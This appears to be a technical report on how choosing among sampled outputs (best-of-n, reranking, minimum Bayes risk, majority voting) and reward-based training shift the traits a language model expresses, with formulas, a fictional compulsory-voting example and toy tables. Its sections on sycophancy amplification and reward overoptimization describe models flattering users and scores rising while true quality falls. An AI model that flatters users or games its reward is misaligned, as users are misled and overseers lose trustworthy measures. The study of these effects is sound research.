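# How Choosing Among Sampled Outputs Changes the Values a Language Model Expresses

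## Sampling, scoring and choosing one answer

A large language model draws its text at random from a probability distribution, so it can give different answers to the same question. Many systems draw several answers to one prompt and use a rule to pick the one the user sees. The rule doesn't change the model's weights (the numbers set by training), but it can change what people read. The picked answers may agree with the user more often than answers sampled without the rule, or lean further to one political side. Whether that happens depends on which answers the model tends to produce and how the rule scores them.

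### What the model supplies

A model produces an answer one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each position it computes a raw score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. A random draw then settles which token comes next. The probability of a whole answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

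$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_t p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)$$

A model and a prompt define a distribution over complete answers. Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, warns against the common phrase that a model "predicts the next best word". The model supplies the whole distribution, and picking one outcome from it is a separate decision.

Developers usually adjust the probabilities before sampling a token. Temperature divides every raw score by a number T, which sharpens the distribution when T is below 1 and flattens it when T is above 1. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) gives a toy example of four tokens with raw scores of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. At temperature 1, their probabilities are about 64, 20, 14 and 2 per cent. At temperature 0.5, the first token rises to 87 per cent and the last falls below 0.1 per cent. At temperature 2, the last token rises to 8 per cent.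 Truncation removes some tokens entirely. Top-k keeps the k most probable tokens. Top-p keeps the smallest set of leading tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, so with p at 0.9 and temperature 1, the fourth token in the example can never appear.

These settings affect the values a model expresses as well as its style. Suppose an answer on the less common side of a dispute could begin only with that fourth token. Top-p would then exclude that side entirely, and no later choice among the sampled answers could restore it. This report therefore uses *base distribution* to mean the probabilities with which a model, at given sampling settings, produces each answer to a prompt before any selection.

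Outsiders often cannot see or change the sampling settings. Aboulalaâ reports that the programming interfaces of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all default to a temperature of 1.0 and that DeepSeek's web product runs at 0.6, but that the first three companies do not disclose what ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini use. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of research on AI-written code, describes vendors moving away from letting users control sampling. According to Anthropic's *migration guide* for Claude Opus 5, a request with any non-default temperature, top-p or top-k returns an error. Researchers can still compare picked answers with ordinary ones on such a model, but only at the setting the developer chose.

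### Five answers and four rules

Suppose a user writes that they dislike compulsory voting and asks whether their country should introduce it. A system samples five answers, and a rule will choose one of them. The n answers sampled for one prompt are called the *pool*. The pool below and its numbers are fictional.

| | Answer | Reward | Quality | Mean similarity | Matching verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
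| A | Yes. Turnout would rise, and parties could no longer win by keeping opponents at home. | 1.1 | 0.78 | 0.35 | 0.5 |
| B | Yes. Low turnout leaves poorer people with less of a say, and a small fine would fix that. | 0.8 | 0.81 | 0.35 | 0.5 |
| C | Yes. Voting is a civic duty, like serving on a jury. | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.5 |
| D | It depends. Turnout would rise and poorer people would have more of a say, but forcing people to vote limits their freedom. | 1.4 | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0 |
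| E | No. You are right that forcing people to vote limits their freedom. | 2.0 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0 |

*Best-of-n* is the simplest rule: sample n independent answers, score each with a reward model, and return the one with the highest score. Here it returns E, the only answer that sides with the user. The size of E's lead doesn't matter, because the rule uses only the order of the scores. Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024) point out in *BOND* that the method takes roughly n times as much computing as a single answer.

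A *reward model* is a model trained on human or AI preferences to give an answer a numerical score. Raters see two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one, and developers then fit a scoring function $r$ whose differences predict the marks. The usual recipe is the Bradley–Terry model, which Google's developers used for the first of their open Gemma models, as they state in *Gemma* (2024). It sets the probability that a rater prefers answer $y$ to answer $y'$ at

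$$P(y \succ y') = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y) - r(x,y'))}}$$

and training adjusts $r$ until the choices that raters actually made come out as probable as possible. Only differences count, so a score of 2.0 means nothing by itself. E leads D by 0.6, which the formula translates into a forecast that raters would pick E over D about 65 times in 100. Best-of-n, faced with this pool, returns E every time. A modest majority among raters has become a certainty in the output.

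*Reranking* means ordering a pool of answers by any score and returning the top one. Best-of-n is reranking where the pool is n independent samples. Translation systems often sample several translations of a sentence and rerank them by a *quality estimation metric*, an automatic score computed from the source text and the candidate translation, without a human reference translation. A question about voting has no source text, so the quality column in the table replaces such a metric with a made-up score for how clearly and fluently each answer responds. Reranking by that column returns C.

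*Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) selection* needs no reward model. For each answer in the pool, the system measures its similarity to each of the others, averages the results, and returns the answer with the highest average. The similarity measure is called the *utility*, and in translation it is usually an automatic quality metric. D's similarities to A, B, C and E are 0.5, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.6, which average to 0.5. No other answer averages above 0.35, so the system returns D. D wins because it shares phrases with the answers on both sides, not because anyone judged it better to avoid taking a side. Bertsch, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *It's MBR All the Way Down*, add that the answers eligible to win need not be the same as the answers used for comparison. A system may compare a few good candidates with a broader sample.

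*Majority voting*, which researchers on reasoning call self-consistency, uses only the final answers. The model reasons to a conclusion several times, a program extracts the conclusions, and the most frequent one becomes the verdict. In *Sampling-Efficient Test-Time Scaling*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) write the vote as a score, which is the share of the other answers in the pool that reach the same conclusion. A, B and C each match two of the other four and score 0.5, while D and E match none, so the verdict is "yes". If the system has to show a full answer, it needs a tie-break between A, B and C, and taking the first one drawn gives A.

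Bertsch and colleagues prove that voting is a special case of MBR selection, with a utility of one when two final answers are identical and zero otherwise. The same principle therefore returned D under one similarity measure and A under another. Calling the result "the consensus" of a model's answers can mislead, because the consensus depends on what counts as similar. Voting also requires a program to extract each answer's conclusion, which is easy for arithmetic but much harder for politics, where answers that say "yes" may have little else in common.

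The four rules each selected a different text from the same pool. Two of the texts favour compulsory voting, one opposes it and one is neutral.

### What "expressed values" means

A single pool can't establish which values a model expresses, because the next five draws might contain three answers against compulsory voting. A *trait* is any yes-or-no property of an answer that expresses a value, such as agreeing with a user's false belief or taking one side of a dispute, and the *trait rate* is the share of answers that have it. Expressed values here means only trait rates over many answers. If 20 per cent of ordinary answers to a set of prompts side with the user, and 45 per cent of the picked answers to the same prompts do, selection has raised that trait rate by 25 percentage points.

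Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, define sycophancy this way. They take prompts in which the user states or implies something false, mark whether each answer endorses the user's stance, and average over answers and prompts. They use only false stances because the mark records agreement, not truth, and agreeing with a user who is right is no fault. By their definition answer E is not sycophantic, because neither side of the debate over compulsory voting is simply false. One can still count how often answers agree with the user on such questions, but a higher rate is harder to call an error.

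None of this says what a model believes. A model that answers "yes" in 60 per cent of draws is not thereby 60 per cent convinced. Aboulalaâ makes the point for single tokens: a probability of 0.7 is an estimate of how often a token follows in such a context, and should not be read as a degree of belief in a proposition. Selection makes the gap plainer still. Switching from MBR selection to best-of-n changes the trait rate overnight while every weight in the model stays the same, so the rate has to describe the whole arrangement of model, settings and rule. (It is also what the user meets, whatever one thinks about beliefs in machines.)

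### When the choice enters the weights

Systems apply these rules either when answering or when producing training data. When the rule is applied at answering time, as in the example, its effect ends when the operator switches it off. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) describes the usual loop for training data, in which developers sample many answers to each prompt, keep the best one or few, and fine-tune the model on those. Developers call this rejection sampling. Afterward, one ordinary draw from the new model resembles a picked answer from the old one, and any leaning the scorer had is now part of the base distribution.

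Recent documents by developers openly describe such loops, with very different kinds of scorers. For *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026), a vision-language model for physical-world agents, the developers drew four reasoning attempts per question and kept those whose final answer passed a correctness check. Filtering for correctness leaves little room to favour one side of a contested question. Shapira and colleagues similarly distinguish checkers of objective correctness from reward models learned from human ratings. A checker that favours agreeable answers is badly specified, whereas a reward model can favour them simply because the raters did.

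The *TranslateGemma Technical Report* (2026) describes how Google researchers used Gemini 2.5 Flash to create fine-tuning data for a different model, Gemma 3. For each of a million candidate source texts per language pair, they compared one sampled translation with one built from the most probable token at every step. They kept the texts where sampling most improved the score on MetricX-24-QE, a quality estimation metric. They then sampled 128 translations of each chosen text and added the one with the best score to the fine-tuning data. Selecting one model's outputs this way can train another model to produce the kind of translation the metric scores highly.

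BOND (best-of-n distillation) trains a model to imitate best-of-n directly, without a stored dataset. Sessa and colleagues at Google DeepMind start by describing the distribution that best-of-n produces. It is the base distribution with more weight on answers that have a high *reward quantile*, the share of the base distribution that scores no higher than the answer. Training moves the model towards this target with two objectives. The first is to imitate actual best-of-n winners. The second scores the model's own answers by their estimated reward quantile and makes the high-ranking ones more probable, with a penalty for straying from the starting model. In a summarisation experiment with n = 8, an even mix of the two objectives came close to the target on both measures of distance that the researchers tracked, while either objective alone did well on only one.

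The method can also approximate a large n without drawing many answers per prompt. Picking the best of n answers that are each already the best of n is the same as picking the best of n² from the original model. Sessa and colleagues therefore train the model to imitate best-of-n with a small n, replace the starting model with the improved one, and repeat. Five rounds with n = 2 aim for the best of 32 without ever drawing 32 answers to a prompt. They note that too large an n leads to overoptimization, where the score keeps rising while the quality it is meant to measure falls.

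According to the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025), post-training for the released models used an improved version of BOND and two related methods, with rewards that came partly from reward models trained on human feedback. Gemma 3's base distribution therefore already reflects earlier selection, so an experiment that applies best-of-n to it measures the effect of one further round. TranslateGemma, which started from Gemma 3, has been through selection twice.

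### What each kind of evidence can establish

Researchers can derive the exact condition under which a selection rule makes a trait more common. For example, Shapira and colleagues prove that best-of-n does so when answers with the trait are overrepresented among the highest-scoring ones. Whether this condition holds for a particular reward model has to be tested. An audit, which compares the scores a reward model gives to prepared answers, can reveal a bias, but not how often such answers would appear together in a real pool. That requires an experiment that samples pools of answers, applies the rule, and compares trait rates in the chosen answers with those in ordinary samples. The comparison measures the rule's causal effect for the models, prompts and scorers used.

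Human evaluation is a check on the scorer, because a metric used to choose answers cannot also give an unbiased measure of their quality. In TranslateGemma's English-to-German results, the MetricX error score fell from 1.63 to 1.19 after the extra training, but professional translators, working on other test texts, rated the largest new model about the same as the old one (2.3 for the new model and 2.2 for the old, on an error scale where lower is better). MetricX was used both to select the training data and as a reward in the later reinforcement learning, so the comparison cannot show which use caused the gap between the metric's results and the translators' ratings.

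## Theory: choosing the answer with the highest score

Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, so we can calculate its effect exactly. We can work out each answer's probability after selection from the base distribution and the scorer's ranking, and then how much the rate of any trait changes.

### How ranks become probabilities

Take one prompt and an answer $y$ with reward quantile $U$, so that a share $U$ of the base distribution scores no higher. Suppose for now that two draws never tie. For the system to return $y$, the model has to draw it and the other $n-1$ draws all have to score lower. Each of them does so with probability $U$, and the draws are independent, so all of them do with probability $U^{n-1}$. The answer could come up at any of the n places in the pool, which adds a factor of n:

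$$p_n(y) = n\,U^{n-1}\,p(y)$$

Here $p(y)$ is the base probability and $p_n(y)$ the probability after selection.

With n = 4, an answer at the top of the ranking becomes four times as probable, and an answer in the middle half as probable (4 × 0.5³). With n = 16, the top answer becomes 16 times as probable, which is the largest increase any answer can get, and the middle one falls to about a two-thousandth of its base probability. Answers become rarer if they rank below the 0.63 quantile for n = 4, or below the 0.83 quantile for n = 16, so best-of-16 makes roughly five answers in six rarer.

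An answer drawn twice ties with itself, though, and short answers repeat often. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, give the exact probability for that case. Let $F$ be the share of the base distribution that scores no higher than $y$, and $F^-$ the share that scores strictly lower. All n draws score no higher than $y$ with probability $F^n$, and all score strictly lower with probability $(F^-)^n$. If different answers always have different scores, the system returns $y$ with probability

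$$p_n(y) = F^n - (F^-)^n$$

If a model gives two answers equally often, best-of-4 returns the better one with probability 1 − 0.5⁴, or about 0.94. That is less than double its base probability, whereas the no-ties formula would multiply it by four. Sessa and colleagues write the same result as the product of the base probability, $U^{n-1}$, and a correction factor that lies between 1 and n and approaches n when repeats are rare.

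None of this requires knowing how probable the model considers an answer, which commercial interfaces often don't report. Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Best-of-N Policy Evaluation for Inference-Time Alignment*, show that ranks among stored samples are enough. Part of their method finds the highest-ranked sample, the winner, in every subset of n stored samples and averages the results. For example, the five answers about compulsory voting form ten pairs, of which E wins four, D three, A two and C one. The answers in favour of compulsory voting (A, B and C) make up three of the five samples but win only three of the ten pairs and one of the ten triples.

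Five samples give a very rough estimate, and the estimate gets less precise as n grows because nearly all the weight falls on a few top-ranked answers. With the multipliers $nU^{n-1}$ as weights, the effective share of the samples is $(2n-1)/n^2$. At n = 256 that is about 0.8 per cent, so 4,000 stored samples carry about as much information as 31 equally weighted ones. Measuring how heavy selection changes a trait therefore takes far more samples than an unweighted estimate would.

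### Why a trait rate moves

Shapira and colleagues use this reweighting to work out what happens to a trait. Let $T$ be 1 for an answer with the trait and 0 for any other. The base trait rate is the average of $T$ over the base distribution, written $E[T]$. To get the rate among picked answers, weight each answer by its multiplier:

$$E_n[T] = n\,E[T\,U^{n-1}]$$

The reward quantile of a random answer is spread evenly between 0 and 1, since a tenth of answers fall in the lowest tenth of the ranking, and so on up. The average of $U^{n-1}$ is therefore $1/n$, and the base rate can be written as $n\,E[T]\,E[U^{n-1}]$. Subtracting it gives

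$$E_n[T] - E[T] = n\left(E[T\,U^{n-1}] - E[T]\,E[U^{n-1}]\right) = n\,\mathrm{Cov}(T,\,U^{n-1})$$

The covariance is positive when answers with the trait have a higher average $U^{n-1}$ than the rest. For large n, raising the quantile $U$ to the power $n-1$ brings it close to zero for all but the highest-scoring answers, so the trait rate depends almost entirely on those answers.

A scorer can change how often a trait appears in the chosen answers without detecting the trait. Suppose that a scorer ranks answers only by word count, with longer answers scoring higher, and that answers correcting a user's false belief tend to be longer than answers accepting it. Best-of-n then makes the system less sycophantic, even though the scorer has no information about whether the user is right. A scorer that favours short answers would make the system more sycophantic. Beirami and colleagues used a scorer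 of this second kind, the negative of an answer's length, in one of their tests. The same can happen with politeness, formatting or vocabulary, whenever answers on one side of a question have more of what the scorer rewards. A reward model may therefore not be neutral about a trait even if its developers never asked raters about it.

Some scoring errors don't affect which answer best-of-n picks. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, gives the example of a score that exceeds the true quality by the same constant for every answer. This score still ranks the answers correctly, so best-of-n picks the same answers it would pick using the true quality. Similarly, a reward model that added ten points to every answer about immigration would not change the choice, because all the answers in a pool respond to the same prompt.

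### Two worked examples

Suppose the chance that an answer has some trait is 0.4u at quantile u: zero at the bottom of the ranking, 0.2 in the middle and 0.4 at the top. The base rate is the average over all quantiles, 0.2. The rate after selection is

$$\int_0^1 n\,u^{n-1}\,(0.4u)\,du = \frac{0.4\,n}{n+1}$$

which comes to 0.32 at n = 4 and 0.376 at n = 16. The covariance formula agrees. At n = 4, the average of $T\,U^3$ is the average of 0.4u⁴, or 0.08. The product of the separate averages is 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05. The covariance is 0.03, and four times 0.03 is the increase of 0.12.

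More sampling can't raise this trait's rate above 0.4, which is its rate among the very highest-scoring answers. Most of the increase comes early, with the first three extra samples adding 12 percentage points and the next twelve adding fewer than 6.

A trait can also be most common at both ends of the ranking. Taking a blunt position might follow this pattern if the reward model scores some blunt answers very high and others very low. Let the chance of the trait be 0.6(2u − 1)², which is 0.6 at the top and bottom and zero in the middle. The base rate is again 0.2.

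| n | Trait more common towards the top | Trait common at both ends |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| 16 | 0.38 | 0.47 |
| 64 | 0.39 | 0.56 |

In the right-hand column, answers with the trait and answers without it have the same average rank. Best-of-2 doesn't change the trait's rate, because only the average rank matters at n = 2, but best-of-16 more than doubles it. Someone who checked this reward model by comparing average ranks would therefore miss its bias in every pool larger than two.

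### The most that selection can do

Best-of-n can only return something the model has drawn, which limits any trait rate whatever the scorer. Let b be the base rate for one prompt. If none of the n draws has the trait, the picked answer can't have it either, and this happens with probability $(1-b)^n$. If all n draws have the trait, the picked answer must have it, and this happens with probability $b^n$. The rate after selection therefore lies between

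$$b^n \quad\text{and}\quad 1-(1-b)^n$$

The scorer reaches the ceiling if it ranks every answer with the trait above every answer without it, and the floor if it does the opposite.

At n = 16, a trait with a base rate of 0.2 can rise as high as 0.97. One with a base rate of 0.01 can't pass 0.15. The lower limit works the same way: a trait in 99 per cent of base answers still appears in at least 85 per cent of the picked ones. A model that nearly always answers one way thus leaves the scorer little to choose between. The covariance formula contains the same point, since for a yes-or-no trait it can be rewritten as

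$$n\,b\,(1-b)\left(E[U^{n-1} \mid T=1] - E[U^{n-1} \mid T=0]\right)$$

and $b(1-b)$ shrinks towards zero as b approaches 0 or 1. Shapira and colleagues find the same factor in the theory of reinforcement learning, and conclude that a model confident in its knowledge, whatever the user's stance, barely becomes more sycophantic.

That reassurance depends on n. With 69 samples, the ceiling for the same trait passes 50 per cent. Even the rise from 1 per cent to 15 per cent, though small in percentage points, is a fifteenfold increase, which may matter more when the answer is dangerous. Training on the selected answers also raises the ceiling. Five perfect rounds of the best-of-2 training that Sessa and colleagues use would lift it to 27.5 per cent for a 1 per cent trait, the same as for best-of-32.

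The limits apply to each prompt separately, so a trait rate averaged over prompts can hide them. One model might side with the user in 20 per cent of its answers to each prompt. Another might always do so on a fifth of the prompts and never on the rest. Both have an average trait rate of 20 per cent, but best-of-16 could change the first model's rate to anywhere from almost zero to 97 per cent and couldn't change the second's at all.

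### What KL divergence measures

Researchers often summarise how far selection has moved a model's output by a single number, the KL divergence from the base distribution. For best-of-n it is the average, over picked answers, of the logarithm of the factor by which selection multiplied each answer's probability. That factor is $nU^{n-1}$ when there are no ties, and the average of $\log U$ among picked answers is $-1/n$, so

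$$\mathrm{KL} = E_n[\log n + (n-1)\log U] = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

With natural logarithms, the formula gives a result in nats. The value is 0.64 nats at n = 4 and 1.84 at n = 16, and it grows slowly after that. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) went up to n = 60,000 in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* and reached only about 10 nats.

Gao and colleagues, like others at the time, treated the formula as exact. Beirami and colleagues proved that it is only an upper bound for a model with a finite set of answers. In their simplest example, a model gives two answers with equal probability and the scorer rates one higher. The system can at most return that answer every time, so the divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, however many samples it draws. The formula gives 1.84 nats at n = 16 and keeps rising without limit as n grows.

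The size of the error depends on how often answers repeat. If no single answer has a probability above δ, the formula overshoots by at most 2n(n − 1)δ. For n = 16 and answers no more probable than one in a million, that is less than 0.0005 nats, so the formula is close enough for essays on compulsory voting. The error is too large to ignore for questions with one obvious reply. When Beirami and colleagues asked a Gemma model for the capital of France, the formula was already loose at around n = 20.

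Even an exact KL divergence doesn't show which traits changed, because its formula doesn't include the scorer. For example, a trait might have a base rate of 20 per cent in a model whose answers almost never repeat. With n = 16, a scorer that ranks answers with the trait above all others raises the rate to 97 per cent, one that ranks them below all others lowers it to almost zero, and one that gives every possible answer a fixed but arbitrary score leaves it at about 20 per cent. The KL divergence is 1.84 nats in all three cases.

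KL divergence limits how much a trait's rate can change, because the divergence between the rates before and after the change can't exceed the divergence between the full distributions. This limit is often too loose to be useful. At a KL of 1.84 nats, a developer who retrained the model to favour a trait and changed nothing else could raise its rate from 1 per cent to about 55 per cent. Best-of-16 has the same KL but can't raise the rate above 15 per cent. Gao and colleagues note that a very small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour a great deal at low KL, while other changes raise KL without affecting the reward.

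They therefore warn against using KL to compare different methods. In their experiments, reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n for a similar amount of optimisation. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, also puts the KL of reinforcement learning much higher. Wahi adds that KL can mislead as a measure of danger, because a small shift can concentrate probability on answers that are close to the base distribution but scored wrongly, while a large one can lead to answers that the scorer judges accurately.

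### How reinforcement learning reweights answers

Reinforcement learning uses the reward model to change the weights, usually with a penalty that keeps the new model close to the old one. Developers look for the distribution that maximises the average reward minus $1/\beta$ times the KL divergence from the base distribution, where a larger $\beta$ means stronger optimisation. The solution multiplies each answer's base probability by an exponential of its reward:

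$$p_\beta(y) = \frac{p(y)\,e^{\beta r(y)}}{Z}$$

with $Z$, the average of $e^{\beta r}$ over the base distribution, making the probabilities add up to one. Physicists know this as the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution. As *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) recounts, it was familiar in control theory well before researchers on language models largely rediscovered it, with a clean statement by Korbak and colleagues in 2022.

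Shapira and colleagues also derive the change in a trait's rate for this distribution, which is the covariance of the trait with $e^{\beta r}$, divided by $Z$. The formula has the same form as the one for best-of-n, but uses the size of the score instead of its rank. Increasing all the differences between scores would therefore change the result here but not for best-of-n.

The two are nonetheless closely related. Since $U^{n-1}$ equals $e^{(n-1)\log U}$, best-of-n without ties is itself an exponential reweighting, with the logarithm of the reward quantile $U$ as the reward and $n-1$ as the strength. Sessa and colleagues point out that moving an answer from quantile 0.01 to 0.02 raises the logarithm as much as moving it from 0.5 to 1, so best-of-n does more to avoid bad answers than to find the best ones. They conjecture, without proof, that this property and its insensitivity to the scale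 of the scores make a model trained this way less vulnerable to a faulty reward.

A toy model from Beirami and colleagues shows how best-of-n differs from exponential reweighting. It has three answers, with base probabilities of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1 from worst to best. Best-of-4 returns the best answer 34 per cent of the time and the worst 0.8 per cent. If the answers have scores of 0, 1 and 2, and $\beta$ is set so that exponential reweighting also returns the best answer 34 per cent of the time, it returns the worst 8 per cent of the time. An opinion expressed only in the worst answer would therefore appear about ten times as often with exponential reweighting as with best-of-4. Yet Beirami and colleagues found that the share of comparisons best-of-n wins is very close to the highest achievable at a given KL.

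The match is closer for some score distributions. In *Sample, Don't Search*, Faria and Smith (2025) assume that scores follow a mixture of bell curves and show that best-of-n then approximates exponential reweighting by the raw score, with a strength that grows with n. By their formula, for a single bell curve with a standard deviation of one, going from 16 samples to 256 raises the strength from about 1.6 to 2.7. They call their assumptions strong. They stress that best-of-n has no fixed target, because each increase in n moves it further from the base distribution, whereas a KL penalty of fixed size defines a single target distribution.

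*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) compares best-of-n with exponentially reweighting 8,192 sampled responses to each prompt. Under both methods, the gain in true reward grew with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons used to train the reward model. This result concerns average quality, so the methods could still differ in how they affect particular traits.

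### When stronger selection reverses the shift

A trait can become more common under weak optimisation and rarer under strong optimisation. With a small $\beta$, the trait becomes more common if answers that have it score higher on average than answers that don't. With a large $\beta$, the exponential weights the highest scores so heavily that a few answers with exceptionally high scores can outweigh all the others.

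Shapira and colleagues construct such a case. For example, suppose that 20 per cent of base answers agree with the user and all of them score 1. Of the remaining answers, 99 per cent score 0 and 1 per cent, perhaps unusually good corrections, score 5. The agreeing answers average 1, and the others average 0.05.

| Exponential strength β | Rate of agreement | Best-of-n | Rate of agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
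| 0 | 20% | n = 1 | 20% |
| 0.5 | 27% | n = 4 | 57% |
| 1 | 22% | n = 16 | 86% |
| 2 | 0.8% | n = 100 | 45% |
| | | n = 400 | 4% |

The rows match up only at the start, where neither method has any effect. Agreement rises and then falls in both columns, but for different reasons. Under exponential reweighting, it falls because the rare corrections score so high. If they scored 50 instead of 5, agreement would already be down to 10 per cent at β = 0.1. Best-of-n depends only on the ranking of the scores, so its column would not change. Its agreement falls because a large pool is likely to contain one of the rare corrections, which make up 0.8 per cent of the base distribution. Up to n = 16, most pools contain none, and an agreeing answer usually scores highest.

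The reverse can also happen. If a ranking generally favours corrections but puts a few flattering answers at the very top, selection would reduce sycophancy in a test at n = 4 and increase it in a system running at n = 400. Extrapolating from a small pool to a large one therefore requires knowing what the top 1 per cent of answers look like, and a small sample may not contain any of them.

### Assumptions behind the formulas

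The derivations require n independent draws from one distribution. The draws are not independent if a system asks the model for five contrasting answers in a single reply or removes near-duplicates before scoring. The limits on trait rates then no longer hold, because a prompt that asks for contrast can produce answers that ordinary sampling almost never would.

The formulas also assume that the scorer always gives the same answer the same score. If a language model judge's scores vary between readings, the covariance result still holds for the scores it gave, but the random variation weakens the link between trait and rank, and the KL formula is again only an upper bound. If the judge scores each answer independently at random, choosing the best of 16 is equivalent to sampling one answer, but takes more compute.

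The theory idealises reinforcement learning more than it does best-of-n. Shapira and colleagues assume that the reward model is fitted to unlimited data and that training reaches the exact optimum. Real training uses finite data, stops before the optimum, and may use a model that cannot represent the ideal distribution. For best-of-n, the reweighting describes the actual sampling procedure, so if an experiment contradicted the prediction, that would suggest ties, dependent draws or too few samples.

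Most importantly, the theory takes the ranking as given. In the example, the trait rose from 20 to 32 per cent at n = 4 because answers with that trait were assumed to rank near the top. How developers train a real reward model determines where it ranks answers that flatter the user or take one side of a dispute. The algebra is the same whether a higher score means a better answer or a worse one.

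## Theory: choosing the answer most like the others

Best-of-n picks the answer that a reward model scores highest, so the reward model determines how the output changes. Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) selection instead picks the answer most similar to the other sampled answers. This gives opinions that the language model expresses often an advantage they don't have under best-of-n. The similarity measure affects the size of that advantage and sometimes which opinion gets it.

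### The formula

MBR selection comes from decision theory, where it is a rule for choosing when the right answer is unknown. Let $u(y,h)$ be the utility of returning answer $h$ when $y$ would have been the ideal answer. The rule uses the model's own distribution as a forecast of $y$, and returns the answer with the highest expected utility:

$$h^* = \arg\max_h \sum_y p(y \mid x)\,u(y,h)$$

No system can sum over every possible answer. Eikema and Aziz (2021), in *Sampling-Based Approximations to Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding for Neural Machine Translation*, study an approximation that needs only a pool. Draw n answers $y_1, \dots, y_n$, compute for each candidate $h$ in the pool

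$$\hat{\mu}(h) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} u(y_j, h)$$

and return the candidate with the highest result. Every sampled answer is both a candidate and a stand-in for the unknown right answer when the rule assesses the others. (The sum includes each answer's similarity to itself, which the compulsory-voting example left out. This doesn't affect the ranking if all answers are equally similar to themselves.)

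The stand-ins should be plain samples from the model. Eikema and Aziz found that estimates based on top-p samples deviate from the model's true expected utility. When top-p removes an opinion, that opinion is missing from the candidates, and similar answers lose the comparisons that would have raised their scores.

The argument for choosing by consensus comes from machine translation. A translation model spreads its probability over many acceptable sentences, so the single most probable output can be unusual, and is sometimes an empty string. MBR selection rejects such an output because little else in the pool resembles it. In Eikema and Aziz's tests with German, Romanian and Nepali, quality rose steadily as the pool grew from 30 to 405 translations, both on the metric used for selection and on a second one. Selecting for similarity also protects against a faulty reward model that gives a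 strange answer a very high score, so researchers have tried using it to restrain best-of-n.

More samples don't remove every source of error. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Guarantees for Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, compare the returned answer with the best one under the distribution of answers that humans would give. They prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the loss in expected utility is at most

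$$2W + \frac{3\sqrt{\log(1/\delta)}}{\sqrt{n}} + \frac{36\,(d\log d)^{1/2}}{n}$$

where $d$ is the length of the vectors that represent the answers and $W$ is a distance between the model's distribution and the human one. Halving the second term takes four times as many samples. No number of samples reduces $W$, and an error in the utility adds another term that stays put. The proof assumes that the utility is a product of two vectors, which holds for some metrics but not for COMET or MetricX, two of the main ones in translation. It also gives only an upper limit, so a large $W$ removes the guarantee without proving that the answer is bad.

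### Voting between two opinions

Bertsch and colleagues proved that majority voting is MBR selection with a utility of 1 for matching conclusions and 0 otherwise. With this utility, $\hat{\mu}(h)$ is the share of the pool that agrees with $h$. They also show that MBR selection with a graded utility is equivalent to range voting, an electoral system in which every voter scores every candidate and the highest average wins, with the sampled answers as both voters and candidates.

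Suppose that 40 per cent of a model's answers oppose compulsory voting and 60 per cent support it. For odd n, a vote returns an opposing answer with probability

$$\sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n}\binom{n}{k}\,0.4^k\,0.6^{\,n-k}$$

The table compares this with best-of-n under two extreme scorers.

| n | Majority vote | Best-of-n, scorer puts opposition first | Best-of-n, scorer puts support first |
|---|---|---|---|
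| 1 | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| 5 | 32% | 92% | 1% |
| 15 | 21% | over 99.9% | under 0.1% |
| 25 | 15% | over 99.9% | under 0.1% |

The minority view fades slowly under voting, which selects the most common answer, but it can take over almost completely with only five samples under best-of-n, which selects the highest-scoring answer.

The same figures apply to sycophancy. If a model accepts a user's false belief in 40 per cent of its answers, voting over 25 samples cuts that rate to 15 per cent, but it raises a rate of 60 per cent to 85 per cent. An average over many prompts can hide both changes. If a model shows a trait in 60 per cent of its answers on half the prompts and 40 per cent on the rest, its average rate is 50 per cent before and after voting, even though voting makes the answers to each prompt much more uniform.

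When there are more than two possible conclusions, the winner needs only to be the most common, not a majority. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, prove that as the number of samples grows, the vote settles on the model's most common answer, right or wrong. They tested this on 500 mathematics problems, with 256 answers to each from a small Llama model. At least one answer was correct on 88 per cent of the problems, but the vote was correct on only 45 per cent and had levelled off by about 64 samples. More than half the answers were correct on only 20 per cent of the problems. On the other problems the vote got right, the correct answer won without a majority because the wrong answers were scattered.

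Scattering matters for opinions too, because someone has to decide which answers count as the same. Suppose 40 per cent of answers support compulsory voting, 35 per cent oppose it outright and 25 per cent oppose it unless the fine is abolished. A program that picks the most common answer returns "no" if it groups both kinds of opposition together, and "yes" if it counts them separately.

### A hedged answer between two sides

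Most utilities used for text are graded, which lets an answer win without belonging to the largest group. Suppose that 40 per cent of answers support a policy, 40 per cent oppose it and 20 per cent hedge. Let the utility be 1 between answers with the same position, 0 between supporting and opposing answers, and $s$ between a hedged answer and one on either side. In a large pool the expected utilities are

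$$\text{either side: } 0.4 + 0.2s \qquad\qquad \text{hedged: } 0.2 + 0.8s$$

The hedged answer wins once $s$ exceeds 1/3.

| Similarity s | Either side | Hedged | Returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.20 | one of the two sides |
| 0.2 | 0.44 | 0.36 | one of the two sides |
| 0.6 | 0.52 | 0.68 | hedged |

At s = 0.6, the least common position wins clearly. The model and the pool are the same in every row, so the utility alone determines whether the user reads a committed or a cautious answer.

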